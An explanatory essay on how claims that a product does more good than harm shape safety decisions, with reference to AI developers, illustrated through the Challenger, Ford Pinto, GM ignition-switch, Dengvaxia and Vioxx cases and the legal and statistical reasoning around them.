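# How claims of net benefit shape safety decisions inside AI developers

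## What a net-benefit claim is and how it can mislead a safety decision

Many products that save or improve lives also hurt people. Vaccines cause rare severe reactions, airbags have killed children in the front seat, and a chatbot that helps millions may seriously harm a few users who are unwell. Companies that sell such products often defend them with a *net-benefit claim*, a statement that the product does far more good than harm. Makers of cars, medicines and aircraft have long made such claims, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers now make them too, sometimes about benefits that are still years away.

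Claims of net benefit are often true, but people inside a company can draw the wrong conclusion from them. A manager who correctly believes that a product saves lives may take that as a reason not to fix one of the ways it kills people, even when the fix is cheap. Whether managers in general, and those at AI developers in particular, reason this way is an empirical question.

### The sum and what it leaves out

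A product's net benefit is B − H, where B is all the good it does and H is all the harm it causes. A net-benefit claim is the claim that B − H is greater than zero. Cost–benefit analysis is the formal version of this calculation, usually done in money.

To add up benefits and harms to different people, an analyst has to assume that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2010) points out in *Cost–Benefit Analysis* that a benefit can be larger than a harm to someone else and still not cancel it, even when everyone agrees on their sizes. An analyst could instead weigh benefits and harms separately for each affected person and accept a policy only if nobody is worse off overall. This rule avoids the assumption, but it is so strict that few products that sometimes cause deaths would pass it.

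Governments have the same difficulty. US federal agencies follow a document called Circular A-4 when they analyse a proposed regulation. Traditional analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, so the totals don't show who bears the losses, as the economist Joseph Cordes (2026) explains in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. A 2023 revision allowed agencies to give more weight to gains and losses among poorer people, but the government rescinded it in January 2025 and restored the 2003 text. Cordes, who reviewed the draft revision, was doubtful about the weights because they combine efficiency and fairness in one number. He prefers to report the unweighted total alongside a description of who gains and who loses. That approach seems better for safety decisions too.

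A net-benefit sum also leaves out consent. It counts every death the same, whether the person was a patient who had read about a medicine's risks before taking it or a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk of being hit by a car. Hansson thinks it may be justified to spend more on protecting people from risks they cannot avoid, and more on protecting children than adults.

The harms and benefits are also rarely equally uncertain. The harm may be a count of identifiable people, while the benefit is usually an estimate of events that did not happen, such as crashes that drivers avoided. Analysts also tend to leave out what is hard to predict or quantify. Defenders of cost–benefit analysis reply that the analyst can add the missing items, or that the total is only one input to a decision. Hansson has some sympathy with the second reply, but he remarks that people cite the all-inclusive analysis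 far more often than they carry it out.

### A worked example

Suppose a product prevents 1,000 deaths a year and causes 100 others, all in a group that doctors can identify in advance. The company could restrict the product so that most of this group no longer uses it. The product would then prevent 950 deaths a year and cause 5.

| | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
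| Without the restriction | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| With the restriction | 950 | 5 | 945 |

"This product saves far more lives than it takes" is true in both rows, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. The product is better than nothing if B is greater than H. The restriction is better than no restriction if the deaths it prevents (95) outnumber the lives the product no longer saves because of it (50), and that comparison doesn't involve B or H. If the product saved a million people instead of a thousand, but the 95 and the 50 stayed the same, the restriction would still save a net 45 lives a year.

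The *total comparison* sets B against H. The *incremental comparison* sets 95 against 50, judging one fix, delay or restriction only by what that step adds and takes away.

The incremental comparison does not always favour caution. If the restriction gave up 120 of the lives saved, the result would be a net loss of 25 lives a year, and a company could have a good reason to refuse it. Those 120 deaths would matter as much as the 95, even though nobody could identify the people who died.

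The total still matters when the choice is between the product and no product, including during a delay. If the restriction takes three months to build, holding the whole product back until then would lose 225 lives (a quarter of 900). At 45 extra lives saved a year, the company would need five years of sales to make up that loss. An executive who compares only "release" with "delay" would miss a third option, which is to release on time and add the restriction when it is ready. About 25 people in the vulnerable group would die in the meantime, and the company would have to justify that, but the 225 lives would not be lost.

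American courts have worked on the same distinction for decades in lawsuits over badly designed products. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, Twerski and Henderson (2009) call the incremental comparison "marginal" and the total one "aggregative". On the marginal approach, a court asks whether the manufacturer could have adopted a safer, cost-effective version of the same sort of product. On the aggregative approach, it would ask whether the whole category does more harm than good. Twerski and Henderson report that American courts have never imposed liability on the aggregative approach. In most states, a design-defect claim reaches a jury only if the injured person offers plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design.

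The two professors helped to draft the rule whose success they describe, so they are not neutral. Owen (2008), in *Design defects*, notes that some courts ask instead whether a design met consumers' expectations of safety. But he still defines the risk-utility test incrementally, as whether the safety benefits of designing away a foreseeable danger exceed the costs of doing so. According to *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, which surveys appellate decisions, courts generally write of weighing "the product's" risks against its utility, which implies a judgment about the whole product. The article calls that wording incorrect because juries ordinarily weigh only the design feature in dispute, as judges intend.

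### Who decides on a release, and what they see

Several groups in an AI company help decide whether to release a model, change it or hold it back. Their roles vary between firms but are broadly similar. Product staff run the service and track how many users come back, which of two versions they prefer, and what competitors are about to launch. Safety staff test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they see failures that customers have not yet encountered. Policy staff write the rules on what the model may do, and they hear from regulators and outside critics. Executives usually make the decision, largely from summaries. The board oversees the executives and may learn of a release only in outline, or afterwards.

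Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that product teams, safety teams and leadership work from different information and under different incentives. Product staff can show an executive a benefit figure at any time, but evidence of harm to a small group may be in one paragraph of a test report, or in a few dozen complaints that nobody has read together. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) find this pattern in older disasters, where people in the organization knew of the hazard but the knowledge was scattered. So "the company knew" can mean that one engineer knew, and the person who approved the release may not have.

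### Two accounts of how firms come to accept harm

According to the *amoral calculator* account, managers knowingly accept a harm or break a rule because they expect to gain more than they lose. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), takes the term from Kagan and Scholz (1984) and describes the account as the most widely accepted picture of corporate crime. Some evidence supports it. For example, executives in the electrical equipment industry told a researcher that they had known their price-fixing was illegal. But scholars have assumed it more often than tested it. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in which the reviewer found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only 2. Those cases involved public bodies, however, and companies under pressure to make a profit may calculate more.

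Vaughan instead proposes the *normalization of deviance*, in which a departure from safety norms gradually comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. She developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger.

Challenger lifted off on 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets, had failed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. It was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'*.

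Vaughan found in the National Archives that the actions a presidential commission had listed as rule violations conformed to NASA's rules. The collection there held more than 200,000 documents from the space agency and its contractors, including over 9,000 pages of depositions. Before she went there, she told Columbia Magazine, she had shared the view that this was amoral calculation, because NASA was short of money and needed frequent flights to earn income from commercial satellites, and managers had overridden the engineers.

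Vaughan found a slower and duller process in the records. Returning shuttles sometimes had damaged boosters. Each time, the engineers looked for a cause, found a local one, fixed it and certified the boosters as an "Acceptable Risk". Several flights without damage might follow. When damage turned up again, the engineers judged it against what they had already accepted, so they came to tolerate more of it. They worried about cost and schedule, so they did not stop flights for the long tests that might have explained the problem. Senior reviewers could not easily step in, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they depended on what each working group told them. Vaughan calls this last problem *structural secrecy*, in which an ordinary division of labour hides information without anyone meaning to.

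On the night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting. They had prepared their charts in a rush, and NASA managers found errors in them and attacked the argument harshly. By then, according to Barkett and colleagues, the burden of proof had shifted, so anyone urging caution had to prove the launch unsafe. Thiokol's managers left the call, reversed the recommendation and rejoined. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, though all but one of those engineers expected further damage to the boosters rather than a catastrophe. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted booster damage against temperature for every launch and found a clear correlation. The working group had the data all along, but nobody had made that chart.

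None of this excuses NASA. Continuing to fly because tests would take too long trades safety for output, whether or not anyone records the trade. Vaughan also accepts that amoral calculation happens. The two accounts differ in how people treat benefits: a calculating manager sees the harm and weighs the benefit against it, while people in a group where deviance has become normal expect benefits from going ahead and hardly see any harm.

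The two explanations should leave different written records. If managers weighed the harm against the gain, one would expect internal documents that call the harm a harm, put a number or a price on it, and list the gain alongside it. There might also be signs of an effort to keep the matter from regulators. The Ford Pinto memo is the usual example. If deviance became normal, one would expect a long run of reviews in which staff record a warning, explain it and mark it acceptable, with each review relying on the one before. The staff would be following the rules as the tolerances loosened, and no document would weigh the harm against the gain.

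Either inference can be wrong. A calculating manager who fears a lawsuit may write nothing down, and a written calculation may be an industry routine that the people who did it saw nothing wrong with. Some harm comes from neither calculation nor routine, and Vaughan lists incompetence and misunderstanding of the law among the other causes.

### A test for the cases, and a ranking of evidence

A case counts as evidence that a net-benefit claim led a firm to discount a harm, meaning to give it too little weight or none, only if all of the following hold:

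1. Someone in the firm knew of the harm before the decision.
2. Someone invoked a benefit of the product in the course of making it.
3. The firm dismissed a feasible fix without weighing what that fix would add and cost.

The knowledge condition excludes honest ignorance. The benefit condition excludes firms that only wanted to save money or meet a deadline, because those are gains to the firm, not benefits of the product. The courts' "reasonable alternative design", a change the firm could have made at acceptable cost, is a fair model for the fix. The fix should also have been available at the time, a limit most American courts apply. A firm that honestly weighed the fix and rejected it may have chosen badly, but it did compare the product with and without the fix instead of relying on the product's total net benefit.

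The Challenger launch does not pass the test. People knew about the O-ring problem, and they could have waited for a warmer day. But the participants argued over the delay for an evening and rejected it on engineering grounds, and in Vaughan's account nobody claimed that the shuttle's benefits outweighed the danger to the crew. An organization can evidently accept a fatal risk without anyone making a net-benefit claim. So when an organization makes such a claim and also neglects a harm, that is poor evidence that the claim caused the neglect.

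Evidence on these points varies a great deal in quality. From strongest to weakest:

1. Internal records from the time of the decision, such as emails, minutes and test reports.
2. Sworn testimony, in which people risk a penalty for lying but are looking back.
3. Reports by official investigators who have seen the records and heard the witnesses.
4. Accounts by former employees, and journalism that relies on unnamed insiders.
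5. The company's own public statements.

Records from the time rank first because people who explain an old decision tend to supply reasons they did not have. Vaughan adds that many of the pressures at NASA were invisible to the people under them, who could not have described them in an interview. Investigators can also be wrong. She told Columbia Magazine that the commission misread how NASA managers made decisions because it had not understood the language they used. Public statements rank last because companies write them for customers, investors and regulators. An executive may publicly praise benefits that played no part in a decision, or fail to mention benefits that settled it.

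The best records also come from an unusual sample. Barkett and colleagues chose the disasters they studied because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they note that intact organizations withhold this kind of material. Outsiders usually see a firm's internal files only after something has gone badly wrong. Firms that weighed a harm properly, or ignored one and were lucky, seldom have to open theirs, so these cases can show how a benefit claim enters a decision but not how often.

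## Putting a price on deaths: the Ford Pinto and the General Motors ignition switch

In 1973 two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, drew up a table that became the best-known internal record of a company weighing deaths against money. They valued a death at $200,000 and found that a change costing $11 a vehicle was not worth the 180 deaths it would prevent. People often say, wrongly, that Ford used this table to decide that paying off burn victims would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind. Other evidence against Ford is strong. Three decades later General Motors (GM) left a deadly ignition switch in its cars. Its engineers had classed the fault as an annoyance, so they never put a price on the deaths.

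### The value of a statistical life

To compare the cost of a safety measure with the deaths it prevents, an analyst needs both in the same unit. The usual tool is the *value of a statistical life*, the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $100 to remove it. On average the hazard kills one of them, and together they would pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Nobody has to name a price for their own certain death. Economists often infer the figure from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

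Ford's $200,000 figure came from a 1972 estimate by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA added up what a road death cost society and arrived at $200,725, including about $173,000 for lost productivity and $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. Modern estimates instead measure what people would pay to stay alive. NHTSA's figure is about $1.5 million in 2024 prices, while the US Department of Transportation's value for 2024 was $13.7 million.

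### What the Ford memo calculated

Grush and Saunby's paper, *Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires*, dealt with a federal rule on fuel leaks. Mother Jones (1977), the magazine that made the memo famous, printed these figures from it:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
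| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The arithmetic is right except for the total cost, which the magazine gives as $137 million. On these figures, the change would have cost nearly three times what it was worth.

Grush and Saunby's memo, which people usually object to because it prices lives, compares the added cost of the fix with the harm the fix would prevent. It does not argue that the country should accept the fires because cars do so much good. The result depended heavily on the value assigned to each death. With everything else unchanged, the fix breaks even at about $690,000 per death. The 2024 official value is nearly $2 million in 1973 prices, so an analyst using it would have recommended the fix.

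The number of deaths was uncertain too. Federal evaluators later studied the whole fuel-system standard for cars, which covers more kinds of crash than the memo did. In 1983 they estimated that it prevented 400 deaths a year and cost $8.50 a car. In 1990 they again found fewer fires, but no effect on deaths.

### The legend and the record

The legend comes from Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness*, published in Mother Jones in August 1977. Dowie wrote that Ford knew the Pinto was a firetrap and had calculated that paying damages would cost less than changing the design. The table does not support this. Its heading refers to the "Static Rollover Test", so it concerned fuel leaking from cars that had turned over, not from cars hit from behind. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales by all manufacturers in the United States, and the $200,000 was a cost to society, not the damages Ford expected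 to pay. The dates don't support Dowie's account either. Ford had been selling the Pinto since September 1970, and the crash behind the main lawsuit happened in May 1972, the year before the memo.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, disputed the popular account of the memo in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the memo for NHTSA as part of its case against stricter fuel-system rules, and had used the agency's own figure for the value of a life. Even the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that petitioned for a Pinto recall and calls the memo infamous, describes it as an argument against NHTSA's standard.

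Dowie also put the deaths at 500 or more. NHTSA counted 27 people who died in Pintos that caught fire after rear-end crashes up to mid-1977, but it did not establish how many would have survived without the fire. Schwartz found that Pintos were 1.9% of the cars on the road in 1975–76 and had 1.9% of the fatal accidents involving fire. The Pinto was therefore average for fatal fires overall, but it was somewhat worse than other small cars for fatal fires after rear-end collisions, which were what people were complaining about. A Ford executive could have quoted the overall figure accurately without addressing that complaint.

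### What Ford knew about the tank

The lawsuit produced better evidence against Ford than the memo did. In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with permanent disfigurement. A jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

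The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). The court said Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could not survive a rear impact at about 20 mph. In one test, at 21 mph against a fixed barrier, the filler neck tore away and a bolt head punctured the tank. In tests of modified cars, a rubber bladder inside the tank prevented leaks at 21 mph, and vehicles with the tank above the rear axle passed at 31 mph.

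The judges listed the cost per car of each change. To stiffen the rear, side members would have cost $2.40 and cross members $1.80. An axle housing without exposed bolts would have cost $2.10, a stronger bumper $2.60, and eight more inches of crush space $6.40. Together, these changes would have cost $15.30 and kept the tank safe if a car the size of the one that hit Gray struck the Pinto at 34 to 38 mph.

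Ford's engineers had sent the test results to the executives who approved the car. Harley Copp, who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew about both the danger and the cheap fixes, and went ahead to save money. In April 1971 a group vice president chaired a meeting that discussed a report, exhibit 125 at the trial, on the savings from delaying even minimal fixes. The engineers who wrote it recommended waiting until 1976 to add tank bladders or protective covers, which cost $4 to $8 a car, because the delay would save Ford $20.9 million. Ford built Gray's car six months after the meeting.

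Exhibit 125 is much closer to the legend than the famous memo is. Ford's staff wrote the exhibit at the time, about Ford's own cars. The judges described it as concerning the financial effect of a proposed standard rather than how many people might be burned.

The opinion needs care as a source of facts, because an appeal court reviewing a jury's verdict has to read the evidence in the winner's favour. Schwartz points out that the judges never mention Ford's main argument, that the other car had hit Gray's at more than 50 mph. Even the plaintiffs accepted that no fuel system of the time could have withstood an impact at that speed. He thinks Ford put the tank behind the axle mainly to keep trunk space and because American manufacturers usually put it there. Witnesses disagreed about whether a bladder was feasible. But Schwartz accepts that the stiffer structure, stronger bumper and smooth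 axle would have made the car safer for about $9, and that Ford probably left them out because of the cost.

Ford's defenders have also argued that other small cars were no better. In 1973 tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a Pinto and a Chevrolet Vega both leaked fuel when another car hit them at just under 40 mph. But a large Plymouth hit the Vega and a smaller Datsun hit the Pinto, so the comparison makes the Pinto look better than it should.

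The memo's method can also be applied to the $9 package. Ford built about 2.4 million Pintos from 1971 to 1976, so the package would have cost roughly $21 million. The 27 deaths that NHTSA counted come to $5.4 million at $200,000 each, or more than $50 million at the modern value of a life in 1973 prices. This comparison is crude because it leaves out people who survived with burns and anyone who died after mid-1977, and it assumes the package would have saved everybody. Still, a manager who trusted the official figure of the day could have done the calculation honestly and turned down the fix.

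### Whether anyone decided to sell an unsafe car

Matthew Lee and David Ermann doubt that Ford made the kind of decision Copp described. In *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative* (1999), they found no single point at which Ford chose to market a dangerous car. In their account, the engineers ran the early crash tests largely to work out how to conduct such tests, thought the results inconclusive, and distrusted unproven devices such as bladders. NHTSA also changed its proposed test in August 1970, just as Pinto production began, from one in which a moving barrier hits the car at 20 mph to a harsher one with a fixed barrier.

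Dennis Gioia coordinated recalls at Ford in the early 1970s and later became a professor of management. He described the recall work in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992). His office constantly received reports of accidents and failures, and he coped by looking for familiar patterns, such as a large number of similar failures or a part with a traceable fault. The first reports of burned Pintos fitted neither pattern. There were only a few, and no component had broken in the ordinary sense, since the cars had failed to withstand a crash. Ford's recall group reviewed the Pinto twice and found no reason to act. Gioia drove a Pinto himself at the time. After he left the company, he came to believe that Ford should have recalled the model.

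Gioia was writing almost twenty years later, and it is more comfortable to remember failing to see a danger than not caring about it. But his account and Copp's can both be true, because Copp described executives approving a design and Gioia described an office handling complaints once the car was on the road. Ford's executives may have been amoral calculators while its recall office followed a normalized routine.

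Nobody in either account defends the tank by pointing to the good the Pinto did. The executives wanted to save money, and the recall staff saw no problem that called for a defense. So the Pinto is not an example of a net-benefit claim leading a firm to discount a harm, although critics of corporate cost–benefit reasoning cite it more than any other case.

### General Motors and the "customer convenience" problem

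GM's engineers left deaths out of their calculations altogether, rather than underpricing them. A single engineer had approved an ignition switch that turned far too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or the pull of a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate. GM fitted the switch to the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. In February 2014 it notified NHTSA of the defect in 619,122 of these cars, according to the agency's consent order (NHTSA, 2014), and it later recalled many more. By the summer of 2015, more than 100 deaths had been attributed to the switch, according to *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016).

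GM's board hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told senators that engineers knew from the start of production that the cars could stall while moving, but did not consider this a safety issue. The engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 called the stalls a matter of "customer convenience" and did not realise that a key in the "accessory" position also disabled the airbags.

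Jennings and Trautman quote two sayings that GM staff repeated to Valukas's team: "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant", and "cost is everything". The first did not protect fixes for the stalls, because the engineers had classed the stalls as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem. Every fix therefore had to pay for itself in a calculation that left out the danger, and the engineers turned down several because there was "no acceptable business case".

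GM did act on the inconvenience of stalling. In February 2005 it told dealers, but not owners, that the engine could stall, and asked them to advise customers to take unneeded items off their key chains. The next month engineers presented two "Best Solutions" to a committee whose job included spotting how a fault affected the car's other systems. Valukas's (2014) *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* notes that neither solution involved improving the switch.

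A repair that GM did not make in 2005 would have cost 57 cents a car, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Repairing all 2.2 million American cars that GM had recalled by the end of March 2014 would have cost about $1.25 million at that rate. At Ford's old figure of $200,000 a death, unadjusted for inflation, preventing seven deaths would have justified the expense, so even Grush and Saunby's much-criticized method would have supported the repair.

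The rule that cost is irrelevant to safety may have made things worse, even though it sounds stricter than any cost–benefit test. Under this rule, calling a fault a safety problem commits the company to fixing it whatever the cost, so engineers on tight budgets have a reason to call it something else. They can do this without being dishonest, because a stalling car is also an inconvenience.

Valukas found no evidence that any employee had made an explicit trade-off between safety and cost, though he did not rule out that cost pressure had played a part. Jennings and Trautman give this finding little weight because, they write, investigations commissioned by companies do not reach conclusions that explicit, and pressure can lead people to underrate a danger without choosing to. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) calls the report "an elaborate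 whitewash". Stalling had already been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls, and in 1976 a federal judge had ruled against GM itself over a fault that made cars stop running on the road. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) also told Valukas in a letter that he had omitted material showing that GM's top managers considered stalling a safety defect.

The critics' argument is stronger. Even without knowing about airbags, an engineer can see that a car that loses power in fast traffic is dangerous. In 2005, a GM employee hit a pothole at 45 mph, and the car shut off with another close behind. The employee emailed several engineers and managers, calling this a serious safety problem and predicting a big recall.

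GM's ignorance about the airbags also ended partway through the period. In 2007, a team from Indiana University connected the switch to an airbag failure, and GM had another outside investigator's report making the same connection in its files, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). NHTSA (2014) found that a supplier had explained the link to GM in 2009, and that by 2012 GM's staff explicitly described an unreasonable risk to safety. By then, GM's outside lawyers had warned it about punitive damages.

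GM still did not recall the cars until 2014, partly because the engineer who approved the original switch had authorised a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number. He then told GM's investigators that he had never changed the switch, so they could not understand why later cars crashed less. An expert working for a victim's family finally took two switches apart and compared them. Nobody seems to have argued that the Cobalt did enough good to excuse the deaths, or even that a recall would cost too much. The investigation lacked direction, which is much closer to Vaughan's structural secrecy than to a deliberate weighing of harm against benefit.

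### Why firms avoid writing the sum down

In 1973 a GM engineer named Edward Ivey wrote a memo similar to Ford's. He took an estimate of 500 deaths a year from fuel-fed fires in GM cars, valued each death at $200,000, and calculated a cost to GM of $2.40 a car. He added that it was impossible to put a value on human life. A GM lawyer who came across the memo in 1981 wrote that it could be among the most damaging documents the company might ever have to produce.

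He was right, and his own note made things worse. GM had been telling courts that Ivey's thinking was his own and not company policy, but it lost that defence when the note came out in a Florida case in 1998. Jennings and Trautman report that the following year a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people who were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu after a drunk driver hit it at 70 mph, and that the courts later reduced the award to about $1.2 billion.

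The economist Kip Viscusi tested this reaction in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave nearly 500 adults who were eligible for jury service short accounts of a company whose car design had caused deaths. In some versions the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save, and in others it had done no analysis. Participants punished the company more when it had done the analysis. A company that used a higher value of life tended to face larger awards. Viscusi attributes the larger awards to anchoring, in which people settle on an amount close to a number they have just seen.

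People who read a short scenario may not judge a company as jurors would after a six-month trial. A cost–benefit analysis also proves that the company knew about the danger, so the participants may have been punishing that knowledge rather than the calculation. But the verdicts against Ford and GM are consistent with the participants' responses, and either explanation gives a company's lawyers reason to conclude that nobody should put such an analysis in writing.

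By the time of the Cobalt, GM was training engineers not to use words such as "dangerous" or "defect" when describing problems in writing. The Vindicator reported that some employees told Valukas they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want a paper trail. The company's training material for reviewing safety issues did not mention cost–benefit analysis. This does not prove that the Malibu verdict caused this caution, since any company facing lawsuits has reason to be careful with words. But engineers who may not write that a fault is dangerous will struggle to warn colleagues in other departments, and the Cobalt's engineers needed someone to tell them about the airbags.

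Juries that punish these calculations probably also give companies a legal reason to talk about a product's total benefit instead. An incremental comparison needs a number of deaths, a price for the fix and, if the company turns the fix down, a record of the refusal, all of which a plaintiff's lawyer can use. A company can say in a press release that its product saves far more lives than it takes without including any of these.

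## Averages that hide a vulnerable group: Vioxx and the dengue vaccine

GM's engineers never estimated how many deaths the ignition switch caused. Drug companies have less freedom to avoid counting, because regulators expect them to run trials that record deaths and serious illness in people who did and did not take the product. But a trial's headline result is an average, and a product that helps most people can still injure a group that doctors could have identified beforehand. This happened with Dengvaxia, Sanofi's vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease dengue. Merck's painkiller Vioxx is a harder case, because the report of its main trial linked the danger to a small vulnerable group, but the danger turned out to be much wider.

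### How a good average can contain a harm

The World Health Organization's *Background Paper on Dengue Vaccines* (2018) gives rates of severe dengue over five years among trial participants aged nine and over. About 80% of the participants had already had dengue. The bottom row combines the rates for those who had and those who hadn't, in those proportions.

| | Share of participants | Severe cases per 1,000 vaccinated | Severe cases per 1,000 unvaccinated | Effect of the vaccine |
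|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had dengue before | 80% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 fewer |
| Never had dengue | 20% | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 more |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 fewer |

The dengue vaccine cut severe dengue by about 60% overall but more than doubled it among people who had never had the disease. At these rates, vaccination would still reduce severe dengue on average if only 40% of the children had had dengue before, even though it would raise the risk for the other 60%.

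Splitting a trial's results in this way is called subgroup analysis, and it can mislead too. If a drug has no effect and an analyst checks 20 separate groups, about one of them will show a statistically significant effect by chance. Researchers therefore put more trust in a subgroup result if someone predicted it and there is a biological reason for it. Subgroup analysis can also miss a real harm in a small group because there are too few cases to detect it.

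### What the VIGOR trial showed in 2000

Painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can make the stomach bleed. In *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients*, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues cite an estimate that this family of drugs causes more than 100,000 hospital admissions and 16,500 deaths a year in the United States. The drugs block two enzymes, COX-2, which drives inflammation and pain, and COX-1, which helps maintain the stomach lining and lets blood clot. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1, so it promised the same pain relief with fewer bleeds.

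Merck launched Vioxx in 1999 and tested whether it was safer for the stomach than naproxen in a trial called VIGOR. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to one of the two drugs and followed them for a median of nine months. The Vioxx group took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved for long-term use. The trial excluded people who needed aspirin or had had a heart attack in the previous year. According to FDA reviewers Villalba and Li, Merck sent the results to the agency in June 2000 to have the stomach warning removed from the drug's label.

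Vioxx and naproxen worked about equally well against arthritis, but Vioxx halved the rate of stomach problems. Severe bleeding, perforations and other serious complications affected 16 people on Vioxx and 37 on naproxen. However, 20 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The rate of death from cardiovascular causes was the same in both groups.

The paper that Bombardier and colleagues published in November 2000 gave the heart attack results only as percentages, 0.1% for naproxen and 0.4% for Vioxx, and presented the difference as a lower risk with naproxen. It also left out three of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx. Five years later, the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication, and that other cardiovascular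 data had been deleted from the manuscript two days before it was submitted. Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date set in advance. It had told the FDA about them in August 2000, so the people who lacked the full count were mainly doctors reading the journal.

The three missing cases mattered most for the subgroups. According to the paper, 4% of participants needed low-dose aspirin because of past heart disease or stroke but were not taking it, and this group had 38% of the heart attacks. Among everyone else, the difference in heart attacks between the drugs was not statistically significant. A doctor reading this could reasonably have concluded that Vioxx was safe for patients with healthy hearts.

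Adding the missing cases raised the number of heart attacks among everyone else on Vioxx from 9 to 12, compared with 4 on naproxen. Curfman and colleagues called the supposed contrast between the two groups misleading. The corrected difference still falls just short of statistical significance, but with only 16 heart attacks, the trial was too small to settle the question and was never good evidence that these patients were safe.

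### The argument that naproxen protected the heart

The trial's researchers suggested that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, as aspirin does, and Merck used this explanation to defend Vioxx. Naproxen does make blood less likely to clot. But *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out that the trial had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether this explanation was right.

If naproxen's protection explained the whole difference between 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, naproxen would have prevented four in every five, far more than doctors expect even of aspirin. But the numbers were small, and the true difference could plausibly have been as low as 1.7-fold, which naproxen could have produced by preventing about 40% of heart attacks. In 2000 a reasonable person could have believed some version of the argument that naproxen protected the heart.

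That explanation did not help anyone choosing between the two drugs, though. A patient who took Vioxx instead of naproxen faced a higher risk of a heart attack whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The explanation mattered only for comparing Vioxx with other painkillers or with no drug. Merck took the difference seriously enough to change the rules of its continuing trials to allow low-dose aspirin. Meanwhile, according to its internal documents, it told its sales force to use a "Cardiovascular Card" that made Vioxx look 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs and did not mention VIGOR.

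### What Merck's statisticians found in 2001

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Those trials compared it with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference between the groups. In a memo dated 8 April 2001, a Merck statistician pooled two of the trials and counted 34 deaths among 1,069 people assigned to Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 assigned to the placebo. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, found the memo among documents from lawsuits over the drug.

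Merck's safety report to the FDA that July gave 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo, and found no specific increase in risk. These figures differed from the statistician's largely because of how the deaths were counted. The statistician had used an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which follows everyone for the length of the study, including people who stop taking the drug. The report to the FDA mostly left out deaths that came well after a patient had stopped. Leaving out those deaths has legitimate uses, but it misses harm that continues after people stop taking the drug, or that makes them stop.

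Even the smaller difference worried the FDA. In December 2001 it asked whether the trial's safety board knew about the deaths. Merck answered that there was no such board, and that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". One of the trials went on for about two more years, during which 20 more people on Vioxx and 12 more on the placebo died.

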